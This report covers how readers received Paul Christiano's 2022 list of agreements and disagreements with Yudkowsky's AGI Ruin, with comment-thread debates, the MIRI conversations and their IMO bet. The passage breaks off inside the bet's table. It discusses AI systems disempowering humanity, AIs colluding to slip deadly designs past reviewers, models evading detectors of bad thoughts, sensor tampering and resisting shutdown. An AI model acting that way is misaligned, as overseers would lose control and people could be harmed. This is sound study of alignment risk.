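# How readers received Paul Christiano's "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", and its use as a model for point-by-point disagreement

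## The two posts of June 2022

In June 2022, two well-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI published long numbered lists about whether humanity would survive it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) gave his reasons for thinking humanity almost certainly would not. Two weeks later, Paul Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. Both posts are about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, as it applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people can. In this report, an itemized disagreement is a public reply like Christiano's that sets out agreements and disagreements as separate numbered claims.

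Both posts appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site, and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum takes only alignment research, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the karma of a post or comment is the total of its votes, weighted by the voters' standing. In the yearly LessWrong Review, users nominate, review and vote on posts at least a year old. A pingback is a link to a post from another post on the same site, and the number of pingbacks serves as a rough citation count.

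Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment. Futures Garden's *Rationalists* (2026), a primer hostile to the movement he helped to start, describes him as a self-educated AI researcher who launched a mailing list on superintelligence in 2001. By 2022 he had been warning about AI for two decades and had become very pessimistic.

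Christiano came to the problem through machine learning. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He contributed foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people judge a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they prefer. He then ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he had founded to do theoretical work on alignment. Readers in 2022 knew him as a respected researcher, since his government jobs and his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board came later. He and Yudkowsky had also argued at length in the MIRI conversations, edited discussions published from late 2021 into 2022.

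### Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky posted his essay on LessWrong on 5 June 2022. In it he sets a very low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AGI with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, without proof that it is safe or an exact match with human values, and he thinks the field is not on course to get even that. He does think the problem can be solved in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he writes, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But engineers usually learn by failing, he argues, and if an AI strong enough to kill everyone goes wrong, nobody is left to learn from it. Yudkowsky says that practically all of the real lethality comes from having to succeed on this "first critical try".

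Yudkowsky's points run from 1 to 43, after three preliminary ones numbered −3 to −1. Section A (points 1 to 9) is about why the test is unavoidable. He argues that AI will not stop at human ability, and that a capable enough system could overpower humanity. His usual example is an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, gets proteins back and builds nanotechnology from them. A cautious developer who declines to build such a system gains little, because a less cautious one will build it soon afterwards. Somebody therefore has to use an AGI for a "pivotal act", one that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His stand-in example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Any system that could do that could also kill everyone, so its makers have to align it at a dangerous level of ability.

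Section B (points 10 to 36) is the technical core. Developers can train an AI only at levels of ability where its mistakes are survivable, and its good behaviour must then carry over to levels where they are not. Yudkowsky expects that it will not carry over. His main evidence is that natural selection optimised people for reproductive fitness and nothing else, yet they invented contraception once they were clever enough. He also doubts that anyone could detect the failure in advance. Researchers do not know what goes on inside a large neural network, and if they train against a detector of bad thoughts, they partly train the system to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He adds that MIRI's researchers looked for a consistent mathematical description of an AI that lets people switch it off, a property known as corrigibility, and did not find one.

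Section C is about the people working on the problem. He writes that almost all of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, that there is no plan, and that more money would mostly produce noise.

Readers reacted partly to the tone. Yudkowsky calls the essay "a poorly organized list of individual rants" and says he published it because the alternative was nothing. He is sarcastic about opponents, and he describes himself as one tired man with health problems doing a job that a sane world would have shared among more people. At least one reader found the essay's organization enough of an obstacle to write *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, which reorders the points for easier reference.

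Point 41 matters most for the reply. Yudkowsky says there that reading the essay cannot turn anyone into a core alignment researcher. That requires "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch", without prompting, and as far as he can see nobody else had done so. He allows that some of his analysis must be mistaken, and that a few people may have had the knowledge but not the skill to write it up, though he is not hopeful about that. Any reply to the essay was by definition prompted by it, so even a very good one could not pass point 41's test.

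### Christiano's reply

Christiano posted *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* on 19 June 2022. He describes it as only partly a response to Yudkowsky's list, "written in the same rambling style" and not exhaustive. In a comment under the post, he said he put the agreements first because he did not want readers to take him as saying that everything was fine. In the same comment he estimated the risk of humanity losing control to AI at about 20%, rather than 99.99%, and considered extinction somewhat less likely than losing control.

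Christiano lists nineteen points of agreement with Yudkowsky, and they cover a lot of Yudkowsky's case. He thinks that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt "coup". He expects the transition from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisable world to take years rather than decades, with a real chance that it takes only months. He agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, and that no current plan is especially likely to work without a lot of revision. He also accepts much of the technical argument, including that training an AI to maximise a reward does not generally produce an AI that wants the reward.

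Some of the disagreements come with arguments, although the list is labelled "Mostly stated without argument". In item 18, for example, Christiano argues briefly that animal breeding is a better analogy for training an AI than natural selection is, since breeders shape the process deliberately. He thinks that if people bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility, the results would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour, and the breeding might fail only far beyond that range.

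The reply is also less of a point-by-point rebuttal than its numbering suggests. Christiano uses his own numbering, and only four of his 27 disagreements (15, 16, 24 and 27) cite one of Yudkowsky's numbered points. Many begin with what Yudkowsky "often" says or "seems" to expect. These respond to years of writing and conversation, which a newcomer could not check from the two posts alone.

### The disagreements by kind

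Christiano listed the 27 items without grouping them. They include different kinds of claims, which can be roughly sorted as follows.

| Kind of disagreement | Items | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts about AI | 2, 3, 4, 7, 9, 10, 15, 20, 22, 23, 25 | Events, once someone has turned the claim into a dated question |
| Strategy and politics | 5, 6 | Argument, and evidence about how governments behave |
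| How research works | 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 19, 26 | The history of science, and the field's later progress |
| How Yudkowsky argues | 1, 8, 18, 21, 24 | Close reading and counter-argument |
| Verdicts on the document | 17, 27 | Comparison with what others had written |

The categories overlap. Item 9 is a forecast that ends with an accusation of overconfidence, and item 1 objects to a way of arguing but also predicts that researchers will learn a lot from experiments.

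Most of the forecasts are about the speed and smoothness of takeoff, the passage from AI of modest impact to AI far beyond human ability. In item 4 Christiano says that AI will improve itself much as humans do research and development, getting gradually better at it, with no crucial threshold at which a system becomes "smart enough to improve itself". He reads Yudkowsky as expecting extremely fast self-improvement to begin before AI makes superhuman contributions to anything else. In item 7 Christiano argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly, so AI speeding up its own development does not by itself doom anyone.

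Claims like these can turn out right or wrong, but neither item gives a date or a probability. Both are also about the order of events, so people would have to agree on what counts as "doubling the pace" before they could judge them. Evidence can still change people's views on these claims, and Christiano's own view has changed. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writes that full automation of AI research might come within several months or might take several years, and that a rapid "intelligence explosion" could follow. He thinks there could be more algorithmic progress within six months of full automation than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. This is closer to Yudkowsky's view than the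 tone of item 4 would suggest. It doesn't quite retract the item, which was about the order of events, and the eighth agreement had already allowed for a transition of months.

The items on research are harder to score because they concern what to infer from failure. Yudkowsky takes MIRI's unsuccessful work on corrigibility as a sign that corrigibility is unworkable. Christiano answers in item 11 that one small group's failure is weak evidence, since MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. In item 13, he argues that a research direction succeeds if any version of it works, so to show that it will fail, a critic has to rule out every version future researchers might try, not just find a flaw in one. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky properly applies this reasoning to AI systems, which might find some way to cause trouble even if nobody can name it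 yet, but doesn't apply it to human researchers.

Item 12 is partly about Yudkowsky's track record. Christiano says Yudkowsky's views on how research goes are not grounded in the history of science or in research experience. He cites two of Yudkowsky's predictions: that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson (they were not), and that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. Two predictions are a small sample, but they are at least the right sort of evidence for a claim about someone's judgement.

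In item 1, Christiano says that Yudkowsky equivocates between two claims. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the stronger claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. No future event will show whether Yudkowsky conflated the two in 2022, so readers have to check the text, which offers some support to each side. Point 3 of *AGI Ruin* says that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. Point 13 says that many of the problems of superintelligence will not naturally appear in those systems. A defender can quote point 3 to show that Yudkowsky kept the claims apart, and Christiano could reply that the essay's level of despair requires something close to the stronger one.

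Christiano makes a similar charge in item 24, about using AI systems to check one another. In point 35 Yudkowsky imagines an AI that secretly wants paperclips reviewing the designs of another that secretly wants staples. The two could agree to share the universe and let a deadly design through. Christiano replies that realistic proposals mostly don't depend on what the AIs want. Developers can use gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network towards a better score, to select for a reviewer that raises compelling objections. Yudkowsky's argument then requires both that the AIs will cooperate and that the activities developers can train for will not work as checks. Christiano says that jumping back and forth between these claims hides the structure of the argument, though he adds that he may be misunderstanding Yudkowsky here.

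Item 27, the last, directly answers Yudkowsky's point 41. Christiano calls the list mostly rhetoric or pedagogy, a collection of points that people had made before, and so no test of who can contribute. As a counterexample he gives ARC's report on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. He says the report describes at least ten difficulties as severe as the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, with about half of them overlapping. A footnote lists the ten. The first, that an AI can tamper with the sensors its developers use to judge it, is close to Yudkowsky's points 18 and 19. Anyone can compare the two documents and see whether the difficulties are there. Christiano also believes they are the more important ones, but that depends on which approaches to alignment one thinks realistic, which is part of the main dispute.

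A flat list also doesn't show how much each item matters to its author, or which items are cruxes, meaning claims that would change his mind about the larger question if he changed his mind about them. In item 21 Christiano says that the two preceding points, "and most others from this list", are not part of his central hopes for alignment. He does not say which ones are. Yudkowsky could have won several of the 27 arguments without changing Christiano's estimate of the danger much.

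Christiano follows the numbered items with his overall criticism, in a section called "My take on Eliezer's takes". He writes that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but asserts conclusions much stronger than his arguments support. He also doubts that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test, which requires stating an opponent's view so well that its holders would take the speaker for one of their own.

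Christiano then says he would be persuaded by better predictions from Yudkowsky or, failing that, by arguments written out in full. If the last twenty years support Yudkowsky's intuitions, he argues, Yudkowsky should be able to predict better than other people. Christiano offers to make predictions on any question Yudkowsky thinks would show this, and expects to do slightly better than him. He compares their dispute to one between two mathematicians who have opposite hunches about a theorem, each formed by years of proving similar ones. The mathematicians would settle it by the ordinary rules of proof, and he thinks disputes that rest on intuition about AI should be settled the same way.

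## What happened in the comments

Many readers answered Christiano item by item in the comments under his reply. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, said he would have agreed with almost all of the reply even without knowing who wrote it. He then listed his exceptions, most of them minor, by number: agreements 14, 16 and 17, and disagreements 10, 15, 18 and 22. On disagreement 18, for example, he was unsure what would come of breeding people for corrigibility. He found the reply's many claims about how Yudkowsky thinks plausible, but did not know Yudkowsky's views well enough to judge them.

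A numbered list makes this kind of comment easy to write, because someone who accepts most of the list can say so in a sentence and use the rest of the comment to discuss the exceptions. The division into separate claims probably mattered more than the numbers, though. In the exchanges on items 19 and 20, commenters quoted the text they were answering, which they could also have done with an ordinary essay.

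### Item 22: a retraction

In item 22, Christiano disputes Yudkowsky's expectation that AI systems will be very alien and will understand many things people don't. He thinks they might learn much of how to think by predicting humans. In the original version, he also wrote that AI systems would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before they needed a superhuman understanding of much of the world.

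Shah objected to that clause. He wrote that making human work obsolete is a high bar, taken literally, and that he found it plausible but wasn't confident that AI would meet it so early. Christiano replied that his own claim was incorrect. He still thought such systems might contribute a lot to alignment compared with people, but people would have different strengths and so would still have something to add. He marked the clause as retracted but left it visible in the post.

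Christiano's concession is small, since the item's main point survives without the clause. But the clause did make the item more reassuring, because it would be very good news if AI could take over alignment research completely while still weaker than people in many ways. The concession was probably also easier to make because the objection came from Shah, who mostly liked the list and was correcting one clause.

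### Item 20: what Yudkowsky meant

Item 20 is about training an AI to imitate human thought. Yudkowsky says in point 32 of *AGI Ruin* that words only trace people's real thoughts, which makes it "hard and probably impossible" to train a powerful system entirely on human words. Christiano took him to be fairly confident that it can't be done. Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, had read the point as saying that imitation doesn't work as a safety proposal.

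Yudkowsky replied "Yup". He said that developers can definitely train powerful systems to imitate human thoughts, but that in the limit they get a powerful mesa-optimizer that figures out how to imitate them. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, which may not be the goal its developers intended.

Point 32 gives some support to both readings. The phrase "hard and probably impossible" fits Christiano's reading. But the same sentence makes an exception for a system that contains "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", and Yudkowsky adds that such a system is no longer really working as imitation, which fits Gao's reading.

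After Yudkowsky clarified what he meant, Christiano asked whether the misaligned mesa-optimizer would arrive before or after superhuman behaviour. At one extreme, he wrote, a system is primarily an optimizer and imitates people because that serves its goal. At the other, it is primarily an imitator and solves problems only because the people it imitates solve them. The language models of 2022 seemed to him like the second kind, because it was easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by setting up a case where they had to solve it to predict what a person would do. He would count each stronger model of this kind as weak evidence that the dangerous change comes later than Yudkowsky thought, and he invited Yudkowsky to say when he expected it.

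Another commenter offered a theoretical reason to expect the change. If a network favours simple explanations of its data, modelling people directly is penalised heavily, because a complete description of a human brain is very complicated. A hypothesis that is itself an agent, and can use the rest of the world to work out why brains are the way they are, may do better. The commenter admitted that some of these ideas had come together only that day. The argument addresses the direction of the change, but Christiano had asked about its timing.

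Yudkowsky did not go through the 27 disagreements himself, so on most items readers had to guess what he had meant. One reader said his stories about nanotechnology were intended to show the minimum a superintelligence could do, while another had long taken them as deliberate exaggerations. Shah suspected that Christiano had misread Yudkowsky's point 11. Christiano took it as dismissing the idea that an AI could practise on safer tasks and then move on to nanotechnology. Shah tentatively read it as a dilemma, in which an AI trained on weak tasks either stays too weak to build nanotechnology or learns the general core of intelligence and kills its makers when they ask it to build some.

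### Item 19: whether checking is easier than producing

Yudkowsky says in point 30 that if an AGI's output could save the world, people can't check it before using it. Christiano answers in item 19 that in almost every field of research and development, checking a result is much easier than producing it.

Eli Tyre, a LessWrong user, asked for five or ten examples from different fields, and for any counterexamples. Christiano gave five examples. He thought the claim was true essentially all the time, but said he had personal experience of only a few fields.

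John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, supplied the counterexamples by pointing to two essays on why money can't reliably buy expertise. He argued that the hard part of most fields is knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, and that a person who can't do that can't judge the work of someone who can. He added that clear examples are rare because outsiders find it hard to see what is going on in these fields. A commenter from the software industry called Christiano's claim "completely absurd", arguing that writing a program that seems to work is far easier than proving that it does.

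The most concrete example a reader gave was Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before someone found a flaw, and it turned out to prove only that five colours are enough. The reader added that subtle flaws are much more likely in something designed to deceive.

Tyre then narrowed his question to adversarial cases, where whoever made the thing being checked wants to fool the checker. Yudkowsky's point 30 was already about such cases, since it compares the AGI to a human "as smart as yourself and trying to fool you". Evidence from ordinary research is only indirectly relevant to them because colleagues are mostly honest. Even so, Kempe was presumably honest, and his mistake still lasted eleven years. Christiano's best answer is probably in item 24, where he proposes training AI systems to raise compelling objections. This could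 help because a mathematician who would never have found Kempe's error can follow it once someone points it out.

Outside this thread, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces the common intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one to P versus NP, the open problem of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. NP is roughly the class of problems with easily checked solutions, so people who get their intuitions from it have been looking only at cases where checking is easy. One commenter there replied that people who order work can refuse whatever they can't check. If they ask for a program that halts and get one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, they can say "try again". That helps as long as some good solutions are checkable. Nobody knows how far this is true of alignment research, and Wentworth has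 since traced much of his difference with Christiano to this question.

### First reactions

Other researchers besides Shah also broadly agreed. Richard Ngo, who had argued with Yudkowsky in the MIRI conversations, gave "strong +1s" to many of the points. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside neural networks), agreed with Christiano much more than with Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky underrated interpretability and overestimated how suddenly AI would progress.

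Ruby, a LessWrong moderator, "curated" the reply, meaning he chose it for wider attention on the site. He wrote that *AGI Ruin* had rightly received immense attention, but that Yudkowsky's views were not a consensus and it would be sad if one set of views got all the attention. He was also pleased to see people arguing in public about how exactly things might go wrong, on a record that others could find in ten or fifty years. When another commenter praised the reply as a solid contribution, Yudkowsky wrote "Agreed explicitly for the record". This was generous, but he didn't say which of the 27 disagreements he would concede.

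Alyssa Vance liked the reply but missed the urgency of Yudkowsky's essay, which said that everyone may literally die and that he needs help. She guessed that this tone did more good than harm because it shook people awake, even though it made some despair. Christiano said he could see both sides and was mostly trying to help work out what was likely to happen. His comment also gave a 20% risk estimate, which doesn't appear in any of the post's 46 items. One reader had expected something between 30% and 90% and said the estimate was a relief. The reader also knew several people whom Yudkowsky's recent posts had left quite low.

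On the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, someone who linked to the reply was a little sad that the more attention-grabbing of the two pieces seemed to be the less accurate one. After reading the list of agreements, a commenter there thought Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer than they had seemed, and were at least not talking past each other, as Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had appeared to do in their 2008 debate about AI.

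These reactions come from people who chose to comment, so they can't show what most readers thought. They are also weak evidence that the reply changed minds. Nanda said it put into words his own vague sense that something was off, and the person who linked to it on the Effective Altruism Forum said much the same. A reader with no background in the field found Christiano more convincing than Yudkowsky, but suspected that Christiano's more detailed language might be the reason. There is also no unnumbered version of the reply to compare it with, so it is hard to separate any benefit of the format from the effect of a respected researcher saying what many people already believed.

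### Objections to the form

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, disagreed with *AGI Ruin* in many places but had not listed his disagreements because he didn't expect a list to be useful. He thought Yudkowsky's framing of what agency and values are, and of how learning produces them, was deeply mistaken. A critic who answers such an essay point by point accepts its framing and ends up arguing about details within it.

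This seems right about disagreements of that kind. Christiano partly avoids the problem by sometimes attacking an assumption directly, as he does with the comparison to natural selection in item 18. But a list of mostly short assertions has no room to build a different theory of how AI systems learn.

Readers also tried to work out which items on the unranked list mattered most. One thought the crux of the whole dispute was item 7, on how useful AI will be for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. This reader wrote that if Yudkowsky is right about that, many of his other claims, including those about nanotechnology and deception, become much more plausible. Another thought timelines mattered more. Christiano put the chance of a "singularity" at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The reader thought that someone who put it at 50% by 2030 should also expect a faster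 takeoff, a less competent response from governments and a higher risk of doom.

One of the longer objections was to Christiano's various arguments about gradual progress rather than to any single item. The commenter did not find them reassuring because he expected dangerous AGI to come from a more brain-like kind of AI than language models. He thought that once that approach became the field's main focus, it might take only a couple of years, or no time at all, to produce something that could destroy the world. The numbering made it easy for another reader to point to agreement 8, on how short the transition might be.

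Other threads wandered off topic. A comment about whether governments would respond well to AI led to a discussion of Taiwan's handling of Covid, and then of the death rates in Australia and the United States.

Another reader thanked Christiano for "an important message that the community needs to hear right now". Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, asked what the message was. The question was fair, since the post has 46 separate items. The reader may have taken away only that a respected person thought Yudkowsky was too pessimistic, which is true but could have been said without the list.

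Christiano did not think lists were always best. One reader had skimmed ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge for the ten difficulties mentioned in item 27 and could not find them in one place. Christiano directed him to the footnote in his reply. He also defended the report's structure, which goes through possible solutions to one problem and explains what is wrong with each, and said he doubted a bulleted list would have been better.

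### The private lists

Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics who was moving into alignment research, wrote a list of his own disagreements when *AGI Ruin* came out but kept it to himself. After Christiano's reply appeared, Marks compared it with his list and found eleven points in common, including the objections to the "first critical try" framing and to pivotal acts. He also named four of Christiano's points that he had missed and found especially useful. One was that Yudkowsky's stories often feature an AI far smarter than it would need to be to kill everyone, when they should be about the first AI able to try.

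Marks also disagreed with both Christiano and Yudkowsky about when alignment failures would start to matter. He thought many commercial uses of AI might depend on solving alignment problems, since nobody could deploy, for example, a smart power grid that kept doing unsafe things. He rejected Yudkowsky's idea that people who needed someone else to point out the problem are unlikely to make progress on it, and wrote that nobody says this about climate change.

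Marks wrote his list before seeing Christiano's, so the overlap is better evidence that these objections occur to informed readers than agreement from people who had already read Christiano's list. However, Marks himself decided which points matched.

Yudkowsky responded, "Why privately?!" He wondered whether people had been afraid to express disagreement until Christiano did it first. He thought the same had happened on his own side, where the tone of discussion shifted quickly once he was the first to say that everybody was dead. He wrote that people who thought they had solutions should talk.

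Marks gave six reasons, starting with the most important:

1. Turning his notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of effort.
2. He had no name in the field and didn't want people to dismiss him as a self-impressed newcomer.
3. He expected someone more established to write a better rebuttal, and someone did.
4. He was generally anxious about posting his thoughts.
5. He was "pretty mad" about the essay, and worried that a reply would sound angrier than he wanted.
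6. He was going to teach a course at Harvard on MIRI-style decision theory and had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture. He put this at about 1% of his hesitation and included it because it was funny.

Others blamed Yudkowsky more directly. The user concernedcitizen64 told him that he had a blind spot about his position as a community leader, and argued that when someone of his standing writes a long, angry post saying that other people can't do original work, those people stop proposing ideas. Yudkowsky answered that a person who writes a list of disagreements with him and then hides it is probably expecting pushback from others as well. Another user, swarriner, replied that this happens when a leader makes condescension normal, because other people learn to copy it.

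Yudkowsky had already defended his tone in the comments on *AGI Ruin*, saying that he had spent years being politer and people had nodded along and carried on with their lives. One reader replied that the harsher approach had led him to make different life decisions. Under Christiano's post, someone also said that Yudkowsky's bluntness made his judgement easier to trust, because he clearly wasn't trying to look professional.

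The user owngrove thought ordinary reticence explained more than fear did. People who see themselves as still learning may write things down to develop their understanding, without believing they have anything to add. Owngrove also thought LessWrong was fairly good at showing that it valued high-quality criticism.

Marks's account partly supports owngrove, since his first reason was effort. But most of his other reasons were about how people would receive him. The essay's tone also seems to have made him too angry to trust himself with a reply, an effect neither side had suggested. He is only one person, and most people who were too intimidated to post won't appear in a thread like this.

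Yudkowsky seems to have been sincere in asking people to publish. Under *AGI Ruin*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had answered point 41 by citing earlier writing on many of the same difficulties. Yudkowsky asked him to name difficulties that the list had left out. Hubinger gave five "off the top of my head". Yudkowsky thought his own were more central, but he urged Hubinger to turn the five into a post and keep adding to them for as long as he could.

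The argument about silence prompted one reader to suggest that people needed a place for ideas they feared were stupid, and another to start a thread for half-baked ideas about AI safety. A researcher also answered Yudkowsky's call with a disagreement he had not yet written up in public. Yudkowsky says in point 19 that there is no known way to make an AI care about particular things in the world, rather than its sense data or its reward. The researcher replied that the human genome does something like this routinely, since children reliably grow up to care about people and dogs rather than door hinges. Another reader accepted that this shows a predictable process exists, but said it doesn't show that a designer could choose what the AI ends up caring about. The researcher asked why that stronger ability was needed, then suggested that developers need it to steer an AI towards the particular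 goals they want.

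## Requests for predictions, from the 2021 conversations to the Olympiad bet

In his reply, Christiano again offered to make predictions on any question Yudkowsky chose. He had tried to get Yudkowsky to bet in September 2021, during the MIRI conversations, where Richard Ngo had already asked Yudkowsky for predictions that had come true.

The conversations were typed debates in chat channels that MIRI set up for them. According to the introduction to the first, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Nate Soares of MIRI moderated and the editors changed little beyond typos and a few confusing sentences. In *2021 MIRI Conversations*, Bensinger arranges the logs in three parts. Ngo and Yudkowsky dominate the first, Christiano and Yudkowsky the second, and the third is mixed. The other participants listed in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* include Rohin Shah, Carl Shulman and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at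 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the final posts, less than four months before Christiano published his list.

In a live chat, a person who gets an unsatisfying answer can ask again, and both Ngo and Christiano did so many times. As a result, the conversations lasted for hours. They also wandered off topic, and the logs seldom show anyone conceding a point.

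### Ngo asks for past successes

In their second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about expected utility theory, and Ngo asked what successful predictions people had made with it. In this theory, an agent weighs each possible outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. Yudkowsky draws on the theory when he argues that a capable enough AI will plan its way towards goals.

Yudkowsky answered that a very basic theory rarely gets credit for new predictions, because people already expect the same things from common sense. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex. This impresses nobody, although no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that someone who wants money will look for a way round a regulation that stops them getting it.

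Ngo agreed that fitting known facts is some evidence for a theory. But he said that people easily overestimate how strongly known facts favour an elegant theory, and that testing it on predictions made in advance is about the only reliable protection against this. He also expected a deep theory to produce results in unexpected places, and gave the example of the central limit theorem in probability. Yudkowsky replied that he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, which seemed too easy to him.

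His better answer was about what to do when no such predictions exist. There are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and everyone already knows how both turned out. A person lost in a forest without a tested theory of forests still has to guess which way is north, though they should be less confident than someone with a map. People who refuse to theorise end up relying on theories they haven't stated.

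This is a reasonable defence of using an untested theory, but a less convincing defence of Yudkowsky's confidence. Earlier in the same conversation he had put the chance of a "miracle" saving humanity at less than 10%, and declined to be more exact. He said much of his pessimism came from how unprepared people were to use a miracle if one arrived, but it is still unclear how much he had lowered his confidence to account for not having a map.

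Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson gave Ngo another reason to worry. Yudkowsky had argued at length about AI that improves itself, but deep learning then produced powerful systems without any self-improvement. Yudkowsky said his argument had been correct but about the wrong subject matter, and that it still applied to what a sufficiently smart AI would do later. Ngo replied that such an argument relies on the hidden premise that nothing else will come along and make it much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and added that people should learn to state such premises explicitly. Even if everyone accepted the theory, a record of successful predictions would be useful because it would show whether the person using the theory can tell where it applies.

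### Christiano asks for bets

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff. In an earlier essay, Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. They discussed the essay on 14 September 2021. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He was happy to argue that the four-year doubling would not come first, but a bet on it would be awkward, since he could win only at about the time the world ended.

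Christiano said that Yudkowsky's views, so far as they predicted anything about 2015 to 2020, had been much more wrong than right, and he offered to bet on predictions about 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his more confident claims concerned what happens after AI has, in his metaphor, risen out of the atmosphere and "the turbulence subsides". Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky kept saying events would take people like Christiano by surprise, and said this surely required some kind of prediction.

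They tried again later that month, in the log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Cotra suggested choosing a basket of AI benchmarks and betting on how many would rise above their trends. Yudkowsky expected this to fail because he and Christiano each thought their own view fitted the present world well, so they would extend the same line on the same graph and agree. Christiano said that was fine, but that Yudkowsky should then stop saying experience had shown this style of reasoning to be bad. That seems right, because observations that both views predict aren't evidence for one over the other.

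Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to a real disagreement about how much one clever idea can achieve. Christiano said he would be surprised if, within a few years, an innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky asked about the Transformer. Christiano looked up the original paper, found gains of roughly 100 times on English–German translation and 10 times on English–French, and counted this as evidence against his view. He expected such gains to shrink as fields became more crowded. He said it would count significantly against his view if DeepMind matched Google Brain's translation results the next year with a tenth of the computing.

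Yudkowsky was pleased, and said they were starting to see what evidence would show that Christiano's view of the world was wrong. But questions then came up about which fields count as crowded and whether companies would publish the figures needed, and the session ended without a bet.

### Foreseeing the end but not the path

The strongest form of Yudkowsky's reply is that an endpoint can be much easier to foresee than the route to it. A defender later gave the example of a Moon probe. People could work out from physics that they would one day send one, long before anybody could say when, or what rockets would be able to do in five years. Yudkowsky's own example was the Wright brothers' aeroplane. After it flew, anyone could fit it into a grand story about the history of travel, but such a story would not have helped people predict the flight.

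On this view, it was up to Christiano to make the predictions, because he claimed to know the path. Yudkowsky named some events that would count in Christiano's favour, such as $10 trillion spent on training one model, or ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year. He asked Christiano to name similar events that would count in Yudkowsky's favour. The same defender said Yudkowsky had also been willing to bet against a large enough set of Christiano's predictions without offering a rival forecast for each.

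A critic in that later argument was not persuaded, objecting that Christiano would have to risk being wrong on many questions while Yudkowsky judged the results against a baseline nobody had written down. The critic also complained that Yudkowsky's models did not seem to limit what he expected to see from one moment to the next.

The endpoint defence covers the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, but not claims about the route. *AGI Ruin* depends on some of those, including the claim that weaker systems won't give people enough chance to learn. The Moon example also supports Ngo's position a little. People trusted physics about the Moon because many of its predictions had already succeeded on Earth.

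Some readers could not tell why the takeoff dispute mattered. One understood why Yudkowsky's argument with Ngo mattered, since people should act differently if alignment is extremely hard. But Christiano and Yudkowsky seemed to this reader to agree about most of that and to differ over what the world would look like shortly before the end. The reader doubted that Christiano would change his work if he lost the argument. Another commenter answered that, if Yudkowsky is right, people must foresee more of the problems before they can experiment on them. Small groups and secrecy would also matter more, and researchers could rely less on warning signs to bring others into the field. The first reader found this helpful but still wanted to know whether Christiano would accept the commenter's description of his view.

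Christiano repeated the request in his 2022 list. In disagreement 20, on imitating human thought, he suspected that progress in language models should have counted somewhat against Yudkowsky, and wished Yudkowsky would say what he expected next. In disagreement 23, he complained that Yudkowsky takes considerations that matter in the long run and asserts that they will matter early. Christiano said nobody can assess Yudkowsky's record because such predictions can only be checked later.

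In a comment on the reply, Zack Davis asked whether experts can have good intuitions that they can't fully explain. They surely can, as chess players do, but outsiders can tell that a chess player's intuition is good because the player wins games. Christiano asked for either better predictions or fuller arguments, so experts who can't explain their intuitions can still meet his request if they have some record of being right.

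### The bet

These exchanges led to one bet, whose terms Christiano set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022). It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano used 16% when Yudkowsky gave no higher figure.

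The stake was credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. One bit means that an observer should double the odds in favour of one forecaster.

| Outcome | Christiano's forecast | Yudkowsky's forecast | Ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
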